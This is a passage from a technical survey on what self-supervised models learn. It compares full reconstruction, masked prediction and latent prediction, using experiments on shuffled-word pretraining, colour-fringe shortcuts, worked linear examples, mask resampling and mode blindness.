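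These results show that the hospital is easy to predict from the representation, but not that training put that information there. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, found that the site of a brain scan could be predicted as well from untrained networks with random weights as from trained ones. Even predicting the site from the raw scan, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 values, scored 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting the patient's sex from the same shrunken scan scored only 0.33. Traces of how the data was collected can therefore be present throughout a dataset, but finding them in a trained model with a probe does not show how much training strengthened them.

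### Colour fringes in patch placement

In an early vision experiment, a network learned such a trace. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, showed a network two patches from the same photograph and had it predict which of the eight positions around the first patch the second had come from. Although this task predicts a patch's position rather than its content, it also requires inferring something about one part of an image from another. Doersch et al. expected that the network would have to recognise objects and their parts to do well. To stop it from following lines and textures across the boundary, they left a gap of about half a patch between the two patches and shifted each one at random by up to 7 pixels.

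The network found another solution, based on colour fringes produced by the camera lens. A lens focuses different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras this shrinks the green part of the image towards the centre relative to the red and blue, leaving green and magenta fringes. The network can use these fringes to locate each patch in the frame, and so work out how the two patches were arranged without recognising anything in them.

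Doersch and colleagues noticed that the network treated some patches as similar because they came from the same place in the frame, regardless of what they showed. They then trained a network to predict the coordinates of single patches. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

They tried two remedies. One removed the green–magenta component from the colour of every pixel, which raised the error to 0.321. The other kept one colour channel of each patch at random and replaced the other two with noise. With these remedies, the pretrained networks scored 45.7 and 46.3 on a standard object detection test. The same network scored 39.8 without pretraining, while one pretrained on human labels scored 54.2. Patch placement therefore taught the network something useful about objects, but only after people had found and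 blocked the shortcut.

Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, tried to automate the search. They added artificial colour fringes to small photographs and trained a network to tell how far each photograph had been rotated. The network could tell the rotation from the fringes, and it learned little else. A classifier using the network's representation named the objects correctly 19.3% of the time, compared with 81.8% without the fringes. They then added a second network, which made small changes to each image to make the rotation task harder. It learned to remove the fringes, and the classifier's accuracy recovered to 73.5%.

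This method removes whatever makes the training task easy, which can include useful features such as a dog's eyes. Minderer and colleagues therefore combined representations from the altered and unaltered images. They pointed out that for any shortcut, someone could think of a later task that depends on it. For example, detecting watermarks requires a feature that is a nuisance when recognising dogs.

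### Training on shuffled sentences

The best-known experiment on language removed word order. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) asked why BERT's kind of training works so well. The models might learn grammar, or they might mostly learn *higher-order co-occurrence*, meaning which groups of words tend to appear together. Shuffling the words within a sentence removes most of the evidence about English grammar but keeps the same words together.

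They trained versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT with 125 million parameters, on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. The versions differed as follows:

- **Normal:** the original text.
- **Shuffled words:** every word in a sentence moved to a new position.
- **Shuffled chunks:** the same, but with groups of two, three or four neighbouring words kept together.
- **Frequency only:** words drawn at random from the whole corpus according to how common they are, which also destroys co-occurrence.
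- **No positions:** the original text, but with no information about where each word stands.

They then fine-tuned every model on normal text for each task. The table gives some of the results, in per cent. In QNLI the task is to decide whether a passage answers a question, in MNLI whether one sentence follows from another, and in PAWS whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. The last two columns give scores on direct tests of grammar, without this fine-tuning.

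| Training text | QNLI | MNLI | PAWS | Parsing probe | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.5 | 86.1 | 94.5 | 80.4 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled four-word chunks | 91.7 | 83.8 | 94.3 | 78.0 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled two-word chunks | 90.5 | 83.5 | 93.5 | 78.2 | 61.3 |
| Shuffled words | 89.1 | 82.6 | 89.7 | 69.3 | 59.0 |
| Frequency only | 66.9 | 71.9 | 58.6 | 74.2 | 65.4 |

Across the tasks that Sinha and colleagues scored by accuracy, training on text with every word shuffled lowered the score by only 3.3 points on average, while training on the frequency-only text lowered it by 18. Even on PAWS, which was designed to require word order, the model trained on shuffled text came within 5 points of the normal one.

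Either the tasks don't need word order, or the models learn it during fine-tuning. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning text as well. Accuracy hardly changed on QNLI, so that task needs little word order. It dropped noticeably on PAWS, which suggests that the models pretrained on shuffled text had been learning to use order from the fine-tuning examples.

The tests of grammar gave conflicting results. The shuffled model scored fairly high on the parsing probe, which finds the word that each word depends on. But the frequency-only model scored slightly higher, though it had never been trained on a real sentence, so the probe must have learned much of the grammar itself. The verb test, which needed no probe, hid the verb in sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb, then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the singular and plural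 forms. The normal model gave the correct form the higher probability 91.2% of the time and the shuffled model 59.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

Sinha and colleagues concluded that co-occurrence explains most of the success of masked training, though they acknowledged that the tasks might be too easy to show what grammar contributes. Learning co-occurrence is not necessarily a shortcut, because it can teach a model something about the world even if the model doesn't learn grammar. For example, "dog" and "bone" appear together partly because dogs chew bones.

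### What the shuffled models still knew

Oddly, the model without positions scored only 57.2 on PAWS, far below the shuffled model, although neither should have been able to learn from word order during pretraining. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that the shuffling had left traces of the original order. The program shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right sequence. Some words in short sentences also kept their original neighbours by chance. Even when the researchers shuffled individual tokens, some order information remained, because sentence length is related to which words a sentence contains.

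A probe was trained to guess which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With the most training data, it was right 72% of the time for the shuffled model, 80% for the normal model and 50% for the model without positions.

They also used harder tasks. For example, we can't work out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him" unless we know who explained the theory. Even after fine-tuning, the shuffled model scored an average of 8.1 points lower than the normal one on the tasks that depend most on context. This supports the suspicion that the original tasks were too easy.

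*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) offers a different reason why order seemed to matter so little. In ordinary English, the choice of words already carries much of the information that their order would add. Most English speakers could put the words "bone", "buried", "dog", "its" and "the" in order, for example. The paper used a language model to do the same for shuffled inputs, and most of the damage from shuffling disappeared.

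Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, studied masked prediction using an artificial language, for which they could calculate the correct probabilities with and without word order. When they hid one word per sentence, a model without position information did about as well as a model with it. The gap widened as they hid more words. Learning word order may therefore help least in leave-one-out reconstruction, although the artificial language had a fixed order and the effect could differ in natural languages.

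### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work suggests that the importance of co-occurrence depends on the type of word. Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, trained small masked and next-token models on speech addressed to children. They shuffled the words in some versions of the data, and in others kept the sentence structure but replaced the words around a verb or noun with others of the same grammatical type. Shuffling did more damage to what the models learned about verbs, and replacement did more damage for nouns. Shuffling also affected mental-state verbs such as "think" and "want" more than verbs for physical actions.

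The original shuffled model also did much worse on a stricter test of grammar. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, used a probe that can apply only a linear transformation to the representation and then links words that end up close together. It recovered 9.3% of the grammatical links for the shuffled model and 81.5% for BERT. The four other normally trained models all scored above 76%. The earlier parsing score is therefore weak evidence of how much grammar the shuffled model's representation encodes.

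Models trained on normal text come to depend on word order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two multilingual masked models in five languages. Scrambling the context reduced their accuracy at restoring hidden words by 91 to 98%. But scrambled sentences are unlike the models' training text, so the drop doesn't show that the models needed word order to learn what they know.

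Large models need very little word order for some tasks. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models written reasoning about competition mathematics problems with the words shuffled. The models still extracted the answers with 62% to 90% accuracy, but accuracy fell below 3% when random words replaced the originals. Extracting an answer from finished reasoning is much easier than solving the problem.

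Another test of the view is whether models also learn regularities that no human language has. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) trained GPT-2 models on nine languages and on altered versions of them, including one that reverses each sentence from the fourth token on. It concluded that the models fail to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. A review, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), found that the altered languages models struggle with are simply more complex or random.

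*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang et al., 2026) compared models of different sizes on altered English. A 14-billion-parameter model had only 2.9% higher perplexity on partly reversed text than on normal text, but 39% higher perplexity on randomly shuffled text. The gap between shuffled and normal text did not shrink as models grew. This is roughly what the view predicts, since a reversal follows a rule that a model can learn and a random shuffle does not. However, the larger models had already learned ordinary language before this training. All of the experiments also used next-token prediction, so masked models might behave differently.

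### Why masked models transfer at all

If a model learns only what its dataset makes predictable, we need to explain why training on books and Wikipedia helps it classify film reviews. Sinha and colleagues answer that word co-occurrence is a useful starting point for fine-tuning. The new task uses many of the same words alongside similar words, and fine-tuning can teach the model much of the rest, including some word order.

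On this account, transfer should improve when the training data have more in common with the new data. Mansour and Heckel found some evidence of this. A model trained on a mixture of their seven collections had a perplexity of 42.7 on Wikipedia articles, while models trained on the same amount of text from a single collection scored between 44.6 and 49.0. A mixture covers more kinds of text and makes any one collection's formatting patterns less useful for prediction.

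People who give this answer have to accept that much of what masked models learn is not a shortcut, because a shortcut would fail on data collected differently. They can still argue that the regularities these models learn need not be concepts that people use. Their answer also does not fully explain the benefit of training on normal text. On ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test, Ravishankar and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, the model trained on shuffled text scored 61.1 and the one trained on normal text scored 73.5, so fine-tuning had not made up for the missing word order.

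## The view that the choice of what to hide and what to predict decides

Minderer and colleagues trained networks on the same fringed photographs with and without an additional network that first removed the fringes. The networks learned much more about objects when the additional network was used, so the dataset alone did not determine what they learned.

The third view, which builds on results like this, is that the dataset limits what a model can learn, and the designer's choices of what to hide and what to predict determine what it learns within those limits. On this view, "reconstruction" is too broad a category for general claims about concepts and shortcuts, because two reconstruction methods can favour opposite features of the same data.

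### What full and masked reconstruction reward

Medina Moreira and colleagues demonstrate the difference in a model small enough to solve by hand. The model has a scale $Q$ and one weight $r_i$ for each of the input's $d$ parts, with squared weights that add up to 1. It summarises the input in a single number, the code $h = \sum_j r_j x_j$, and rebuilds each part $x_i$ as $Q r_i h$. Each part is assumed to average zero, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the parts, and its other entries measure how much two different parts vary together.

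In full reconstruction, the model sees every part and has to rebuild every part. Its average squared error is

$$\text{total variance} - 2Q\, r^\top \Sigma r + Q^2\, r^\top \Sigma r.$$

The best scale is $Q = 1$, which reduces the error by $r^\top \Sigma r$, the variance of the code. The error is therefore lowest when the code stores the combination of parts that varies most. *Principal component analysis* (PCA), a standard way of summarising data, finds the same combination.

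In masked prediction, the program hides each part with probability $\rho$, computes the code from the visible parts and counts the error only on the hidden ones. A hidden part $i$ can benefit only from a visible part $j$. Such a pair occurs with probability $\rho(1-\rho)$, and no part can be hidden and visible at once. The term of the error that is linear in $Q$ is therefore

$$-2Q\,\rho(1-\rho)\sum_{i \neq j} r_i r_j \Sigma_{ij} = -2Q\,\rho(1-\rho)\, r^\top(\Sigma - \operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\, r.$$

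Subtracting $\operatorname{diag}\Sigma$ removes the variances, so each part contributes only through its covariances with other parts, no matter how large its own variance is.

The error also includes a quadratic term, $Q^2 H(r)$, where $H(r)$ is the product of the visible code's variance and the hidden parts' share of the squared weights, averaged over all masks. This term penalizes noisy parts, because they add variance to the code without improving the predictions. When $C(r) = \rho(1-\rho)\, r^\top(\Sigma - \operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\, r$ is positive, masked prediction at the best scale reduces the error by $C(r)^2 / H(r)$.

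### A faulty pixel and a camera setting

Suppose an image has four pixels. Three of them show a piece of tissue whose thickness differs between patients. Thickness adds the same amount to all three, with a variance of 1, and each of the three also has independent noise with a variance of 0.5. The fourth pixel is faulty and records only noise, with a variance of 9.

The model can store the thickness by giving the three tissue pixels equal weights of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or it can copy the faulty pixel. The first code has variance $(3 \times 1.5 + 6 \times 1)/3 = 3.5$ and the second has variance 9, so full reconstruction leads the model to store the noise. Masked prediction removes each pixel's own variance from the sum. This leaves $6 \times 1/3 = 2$ for the thickness and 0 for the faulty pixel, before both are multiplied by the common factor $\rho(1-\rho)$, so the model stores the thickness instead.

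Now suppose the frame also has three pixels at its edge that show an empty background. Each pixel's brightness is the camera's exposure setting, which has a variance of 4, plus independent noise of 0.5. The reward for storing the exposure is $6 \times 4/3 = 8$, compared with 2 for storing the thickness, so masked prediction favours the camera artifact.

The quadratic term does not change the order. If the program hides half of the pixels on average, $C$ is 0.5 for the thickness and 2 for the exposure. To find $H$ for the thickness, consider its three pixels. With probability 3/8, one is visible and two are hidden, and with probability 3/8 it is the other way round. In the remaining cases nothing is visible or nothing is hidden, so they add nothing. This gives

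$$H = \tfrac{3}{8}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{5}{3}\right) = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

and the error falls by $0.5^2 / \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.75$. The same calculation for the exposure gives $H = 13/12$ and a reduction of 3.69.

| What the code stores | Full reconstruction | Masked prediction, before the factor $\rho(1-\rho)$ | Masked prediction, error reduction at $\rho = 0.5$ |
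|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue thickness | 3.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Faulty pixel | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure setting | 12.5 | 8 | 3.69 |

Masking thus removes noise confined to one part, but not an artifact that several parts share. The exposure setting is redundant across the background pixels, as a natural latent must be. A model with room for two numbers could store both the exposure and the thickness, so the competition between them matters most when the representation is small.

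### Where masking succeeds and principal component analysis fails

Medina Moreira and colleagues prove a general version of the first half of this example. In their data, each of $d$ parts contains a shared signal, multiplied by that part's own random weight, plus that part's own noise. The noise variances differ from part to part but average 1. They measure how closely the learned weights line up with the signal's weights using cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones.

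The theorem assumes that no part is almost free of noise and that the noise variances are not too widely spread. Then, once the number of inputs per part passes some finite threshold, every best solution of the masked problem has a similarity above a fixed positive value, with a probability that approaches 1 as $d$ grows. For PCA, the similarity falls to zero if the noise variances have no upper limit, no matter how many inputs per part there are. The same happens with an upper limit if the signal is too weak to stand out from the noisiest parts and the distribution of the variances meets a further technical condition.

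The guarantee is very loose. For one noise distribution, with variances between 0.25 and 2.5, the formulas in the proof require about 31,000 inputs per part to guarantee a similarity of only 0.02. In simulations, masking achieved a far higher similarity with far fewer inputs.

Masking's advantage over PCA depends on unequal noise. When every part is equally noisy, the calculated threshold is the same for both methods. A simpler remedy for unequal noise is to divide each part by its own standard deviation before applying PCA, which generally recovered the signal better than masking did in the simulations. In the pixel example, this would give scores of 1 for the faulty pixel, 2.33 for the thickness and 2.78 for the exposure, so like masking, it would discard the noise and keep the artifact.

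### Fresh masks on the same data

Another choice is how often to change the mask. The program can draw one mask for each input and reuse it throughout training, draw a fixed set of $K$ masks, or draw a fresh one every time. All three hide the same share of the input on average. For a weak signal, Medina Moreira and colleagues calculate that the model starts to find the signal at roughly

$$\frac{\kappa_2}{\beta^2}\cdot\frac{K - 1 + m}{K}$$

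inputs per part. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the signal, $\kappa_2$ is the average squared noise variance, and $m$ stands for $1/(2\rho(1-\rho))$, which is 2 when the program hides half of the parts and larger at any other rate. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but is not a proof.

At a masking rate of one half, reusing a single mask requires twice as many inputs as using fresh masks. At BERT's rate of 15%, it requires 3.9 times as many, or 1.3 times as many with ten masks per input. The requirement is higher at extreme rates because few parts are visible or few are hidden, so each mask provides only a few distinct prediction problems.

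Fresh masks mainly make up for a shortage of data. With enough data, a single mask per input would do, because new inputs bring new masks. But a model trained with fresh masks can also start to rely more on the cleaner parts as soon as it begins to find the signal, which a model trained with one reused mask per input does not do. In three artificial cases with the same $\kappa_2$, a model trained with one reused mask needed 2.28 inputs per part every time. With fresh masks, it needed 0.52 when the parts had two equally common noise levels, 0.44 when a few parts were very noisy, and 0.55 when a third of the parts were very clean.

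Earlier experiments had found little benefit from fresh masks, and Medina Moreira and colleagues suggest two reasons. In language, the comparison for RoBERTa used ten fixed masks per passage rather than one. In vision, developers usually crop and flip each image at random, so even a fixed mask covers different content every time.

They therefore trained an image model without random crops or flips on ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training images in 100 classes, and hid 75% of the patches. A simple classifier on the frozen representation was right 25.3% of the time with one reused mask per image and 40.0% with fresh masks. The correct class was among its five best guesses 51.2% and 68.8% of the time, respectively. Full reconstruction scored 39.0% on this second measure, even at its best point in training. Masking therefore helped even with a reused mask, and changing the mask helped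 further. These figures come from single runs. Restoring crops and flips greatly improved the model with reused masks and closed much of the gap with fresh masks.

A smaller network trained on 40,000 images from CIFAR-10 showed the same trend. With 62.5% of each image hidden, its average accuracy generally rose as the number of masks per image increased from 1 to 32, approaching the accuracy with fresh masks. The trend remained when the researchers compared all the networks after the same number of training steps.

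For language, they trained BERT-Medium, a model with about 51 million parameters, on 3.8 million short passages, each of which it saw 109 times. It averaged 62.7 over eight language tasks with one mask per passage, 65.8 with ten, and 66.4 with fresh masks. The exception was RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, where fresh masks did worst, though all three scores were close to chance.

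### Variance and usefulness in images

The idea that full reconstruction favours the wrong features is older than this theory. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) used PCA to separate images into patterns, ordered by how much of the variation between pixels each explains. In photographs, the leading patterns are mostly broad areas of light and dark, and fine detail comes later.

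They trained a classifier on images from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, keeping only some of these patterns in each image. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with the leading patterns that explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the last patterns, which explain only 20% (the two sets overlap slightly). The details that help most in recognising an object therefore make little difference to the reconstruction error. The mismatch was greater for images with backgrounds, for higher resolutions and for finer distinctions between classes. For images without backgrounds, much the same patterns were useful for reconstruction and classification.

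An autoencoder also learns the leading patterns first. Its reconstructions can look good long before it has learned the details that distinguish classes. This may be why masked autoencoders keep improving at classification after 1,600 passes through ImageNet.

In another experiment, Balestriero and LeCun compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error on a set of ten ImageNet classes. Their classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%, so a low reconstruction error is compatible with both good and poor features. The better autoencoders had also learned from the class labels, which added useful features without increasing the reconstruction error. The result therefore does not show that reconstruction alone would find such good features.

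Hiding parts of the image can reduce the mismatch, but not every kind of damage does. Suppose that the program adds random noise of variance $a$ to every pixel and the model has to recover the clean image. Storing a pattern of variance $v$ then reduces the error by

$$\frac{v^2}{v + a}.$$

This rises with $v$, so the patterns keep the same order however much noise the program adds. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, in a linear model, this kind of noise does not change how useful the representation is for any later task. Masking does change the order, and in their calculations it helped on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On images of handwritten Arabic digits, it did harm unless the program hid single pixels instead of larger patches. The best patch size also varied between datasets.

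### How much to hide

Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, suggest why the amount hidden matters. They assume that an image comes from a hierarchy of latent variables. A variable near the top, such as the kind of animal, influences variables below it, such as the shape of an ear, and these influence the texture of small regions and finally the pixels. Each step also adds its own detail.

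For any mask, there is a smallest set of latents that contains everything the visible part can reveal about the hidden part. Kong and colleagues prove that an ideal masked autoencoder recovers exactly this set, up to a relabelling that loses no information. The proof assumes that each step of the hierarchy is reversible and that the representation has the right size.

The mask determines which latents are in the set. If it hides a small patch in the middle of a dog's ear, the model can fill the gap from the surrounding fur and needs only latents for local texture. If it hides the whole head, the visible legs and body can help only through something they share with the head, such as the kind of animal or its pose. If it hides everything except one patch of fur, that patch again shares mostly local texture with its surroundings. The theory therefore predicts that hiding too much has a similar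 effect to hiding too little.

To test this, Kong and colleagues trained models on ImageNet with different shares of each image hidden. They fitted a simple classifier to the frozen representations using photographs, then tested it on other photographs and on sketches, which lack most of a photograph's colour and texture. They also measured shape bias, the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its shape and texture suggest different classes.

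| Share hidden | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on sketches (%) | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5 | 7.3 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 53.6 | 10.3 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 60.1 | 12.6 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 67.4 | 15.5 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 63.0 | 10.5 | 0.20 |

All three measures peak with 75% hidden and fall at 90%, as the theory predicts. But the two extremes differ more than Kong and colleagues suggest. With 90% hidden, the model did better on photographs than with 50% hidden, and much better than with 10%. On sketches it did worse than with 50% hidden, which fits the idea that it relied more on texture.

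The results for patch size are less clear. With 75% of the image hidden, accuracy on photographs was 62.6% when the program hid squares of 8 pixels, 69.0% at 16 pixels and 73.3% at 32. The increase makes sense because larger squares leave less to copy from nearby. However, the paper's text describes a significant fall at 32 pixels, which contradicts its table.

In this theory, a "high-level" latent is one that influences many pixels, whether or not people find it meaningful. A camera's exposure setting, for example, affects the whole image, so it is near the top of the hierarchy. Large masks make local texture less useful for filling the gap, but the exposure setting remains just as useful.

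Kong and colleagues also point out that random masks don't depend on the structure of the image. They suggest excluding from the loss any hidden pixels that border visible ones, because a model can fill these in by extending nearby colours. Doersch and colleagues left a gap between their patches for the same reason.

### Predicting a representation instead of pixels

The designer can also change the target. In *latent prediction*, the model predicts the representation of the hidden part rather than its raw values. I-JEPA, an image model that Assran and colleagues published in 2023, is a well-known example. One network computes a representation of the visible patches. A second network, a slowly updated copy of the first, computes representations of the hidden regions, and a predictor estimates these from the representation of the visible patches and the positions of the hidden regions. If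 the exact arrangement of grass blades is impossible to predict, the second network can leave it out of the target, whereas a model that predicts pixels is penalized for every blade it gets wrong.

This freedom allows both networks to give the same output for every image, which would make the predictions perfect and the representation useless. The slow updates can prevent this, as can an additional loss that keeps the representations spread out.

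Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out when a target of this kind is better. They studied *joint embedding*, a close relative of masked latent prediction. The model receives two altered versions of each input, for example with changed colours or added noise, and has to give both similar representations while keeping the representations of different inputs apart. They compared this with a method in which the model receives one altered version and has to reconstruct the original.

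Both problems have exact solutions for linear models. Consider a component of the data with variance $v$, to which the random alterations add variance $a$. In their setting, the two methods rank the components as follows and keep the highest:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v^2}{v+a}, \qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v+a}.$$

How strongly reconstruction favors a component depends on the component's size as well as its stability, while for joint embedding it depends only on the share of the component's variance that does not come from the alterations.

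Suppose that a useful component has a variance of 1, the exposure setting has a variance of 9, and the alterations add 1 to each. Reconstruction scores the useful component at 0.5 and the exposure at 8.1. Joint embedding scores them at 0.5 and 0.9, so both methods score the exposure higher. If the designer also varies the exposure at random as part of the alterations, joint embedding drops the exposure in favor of the useful component once this adds a further variance of more than 8, which is close to the exposure's original variance of 9. Reconstruction drops it only when the further variance exceeds 152.

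Van Assel and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, the two unlabelled methods both need alterations that sufficiently disturb the irrelevant components. With enough examples, a model trained on labels will learn that exposure is irrelevant, because images with the same label have different exposures. The unlabelled methods don't have this information.

They also tested larger networks on ImageNet-100 images with increasing amounts of damage. From the mildest damage to the most severe, the accuracy of a masked autoencoder fell by an average of 25.1% of its starting value, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, both joint-embedding methods. On pixelated images, the masked autoencoder's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.8% and DINO's from 68.7% to 60.2%. The three methods also alter the images differently, and BYOL used a different kind of network, so the prediction target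 may not explain the whole gap.

### Which features latent prediction keeps

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue in *Predictive Closure* that a model that can choose its own target keeps the set of features that is easiest to predict, but that this does not hold for each feature separately. They study models that predict the representation of the next frame of a video, so the hidden part is the future.

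Consider a traffic light that changes at random. Its next colour is unpredictable, so storing the colour adds to the error. But its present colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will move. If the representation includes the cyclist, it may be worth including the light too. Levy and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an ideally trained model keeps the set of features $S$ that maximises

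$$I(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)),$$

the mutual information between the set's present values and its next values, among all the sets that fit the capacity of the representation.

They tested this on artificial videos made from small photographs, with a representation of only three numbers. In one test, a light took one of two colours at random, and with probability $q$ its colour determined which of two photographs the program would replace in the next frame. As $q$ rose, a probe could read the light's colour more accurately from the representation, although the light's next colour was as unpredictable as before.

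In another test, the videos contained two pairs of photographs. Making one pair more predictable improved its representation and worsened that of the other pair, which had not changed. Whether a model keeps a feature can therefore depend on unrelated features that compete for the same space. Levy and colleagues also added a loss for reconstructing one photograph in a pair. At the largest weight they tried, a probe could recognise the other photograph almost as well as the first, though the model never had to reconstruct it. These results come from very small models, and the size of the effects in large models trained on natural video is unknown.

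The theory also explains some failures of latent prediction. Levy and colleagues describe an experiment in which the Enigma Team added a small pattern to every frame of each video. When the pattern stayed constant within a video, it took up most of the representation, because it was perfectly predictable and the moving scene behind it was not. When the pattern changed at random from frame to frame, the model did not encode it. In an experiment by Karmann and colleagues, a model of the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball.

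A watermark or camera setting that stays the same throughout a video would have the same advantage as the fixed pattern. Latent prediction therefore does not solve the problem of shared artifacts by itself, but it lets the designer solve it by choosing pairs of observations between which the artifact changes and the thing of interest stays the same.

### The case for predicting raw values

Reconstruction has advantages when the nuisance variation is weak. Suppose the useful component still has a variance of 1, but the nuisance has a variance of 0.25. The alterations disturb the useful component more, adding 1 to its variance and 0.1 to that of the nuisance. This could happen if random crops often leave out a small object but don't change the tint of the background. Reconstruction scores the useful component at 0.5 and the nuisance at 0.18, so it keeps the useful component. Joint embedding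 scores them at 0.5 and 0.71, so it keeps the nuisance instead. Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction when the irrelevant components are small and the designer knows little about which alterations would help. With a single useful component, the two methods are equally demanding when the nuisance has the same variance as that component.

Latent prediction can also discard important information. In an experiment by Pendharkar that Levy and colleagues cite, a visual cue appeared at random and determined which action would earn a reward. The cue helped predict nothing else in the video, and a probe could barely detect it in the representation. Full reconstruction would encourage a model to encode such a cue if it covered enough pixels. Masked reconstruction within a frame would do so only if the cue covered more than one patch, because each patch would then help predict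 the others.

In the published scores, no single target does best on every task. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) lists results for a masked autoencoder and I-JEPA with networks of the same size. All of these scores except the second come from a simple classifier on the frozen representation. For the second, the whole network was trained further on 1% of the labels. The counting and distance tasks use computer-generated scenes of simple objects.

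| Task | Masked autoencoder (%) | I-JEPA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet with 1% of the labels | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3 | 87.5 |
| Species of plants and animals | 32.9 | 47.6 |
| Counting objects | 90.5 | 86.7 |
| Judging distance | 72.4 | 72.4 |

I-JEPA was better at recognising what an image shows, while the masked autoencoder was better at counting, where the exact position of every object matters. The two were equal on distance. I-JEPA was trained for 300 passes through the data and the masked autoencoder for 1,600, so the difference in what they predict may not be the only reason for these gaps.

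Methods that predict representations also differ widely. With a somewhat smaller network, data2vec scored 72.7% on counting and 53.0% on distance, while I-JEPA scored 85.6% and 71.2%. Giakoumoglou and colleagues added a random variable to I-JEPA so that it could represent several possible contents for a hidden region, and their version reached 89.4% and 73.8% at that size. On both tasks, the gap between data2vec and I-JEPA is much larger than the gap between I-JEPA and the masked autoencoder, so "latent prediction" may be as coarse a category as "reconstruction".

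A representation that scores low with a simple classifier may still contain much of the information that classification needs, in a form that the classifier cannot use. Balestriero and LeCun note that masked autoencoders reach about 70% on ImageNet with a frozen representation and 84% after further training of the whole network. The choice of target matters less for a developer who plans to retrain the network.

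### What the designer has to know

In all the examples where a design removes a shared artifact, someone has to know that it is an artifact. A designer who varies the exposure at random must already believe that exposure does not matter. Van Assel and colleagues acknowledge that the irrelevant components are usually unknown in practice. Balestriero and LeCun can tell in advance whether a type of noise will change what a linear model learns, but they need to know the later task to tell whether the change will help.

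This weakens the third view as an explanation of how a model could arrive at human concepts by itself. If people choose the alterations, some of the agreement between the model's features and human concepts comes from the people. Even a random mask can carry human knowledge through the share of the image it hides. In the experiments of Kong and colleagues, 75% stands out because the resulting representations do best at sorting photographs into classes that people defined, and nothing in the images themselves indicates that it is the right share.

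## Does accurate reconstruction fix what the representation contains?

Suppose that half of the sequences in a dataset are all A and the other half all B, but a model gives all-A sequences a probability of 90% and all-B sequences 10%. If one symbol is hidden, the model predicts it with certainty from the others, so its leave-one-out loss is zero, the lowest possible. Yet its distribution is 0.4 away from the true one in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

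Hiding more symbols makes no difference as long as one stays visible, because one symbol reveals all the others. Only when the program hides the whole sequence does the model have to rely on its belief about how common each kind is. Its average log loss then exceeds the best possible by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural.

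This model can at least tell A from B. A second model could make a worse error by treating each half of a sequence as all A or all B, independently of the other half. If each half has at least two symbols, this model also predicts every left-out symbol perfectly from the other symbols in the same half. But it has two independent latents, while the data have only one. A model can therefore get a perfect leave-one-out score and still be wrong about how many latents there are, or about how common their values are.

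These examples suggest that whether accurate reconstruction fixes what the representation contains depends on which parts the program hides, as the third view claims. On the first view, a model that predicts well should end up with the latents that other observers of the data would find.

### Mode blindness

Cai and Shi developed the first example into a general theory. They study data with two *modes*, or well-separated kinds of input, such as computer code and prose. Their model describes each mode correctly but may be wrong about its weight, which is how common it is. The model's *excess risk* is how much its average masked loss exceeds that of the true distribution. They call it *mode blindness* when the excess risk is close to zero even though the weights are badly wrong.

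Let $w$ be the true weight of the first mode and $\lambda$ the weight in the model. The total cost of the error, $\mathrm{kl}(w \| \lambda)$, is 0.51 nats in the example. For any mask, it splits exactly into two terms:

$$\mathrm{kl}(w \| \lambda) = \text{error about the visible parts} + \text{error about the hidden parts, given the visible ones}.$$

The masked training loss includes only the second term. If the visible parts determine which mode the input belongs to, nearly all of the error is in the first term, which training does not correct.

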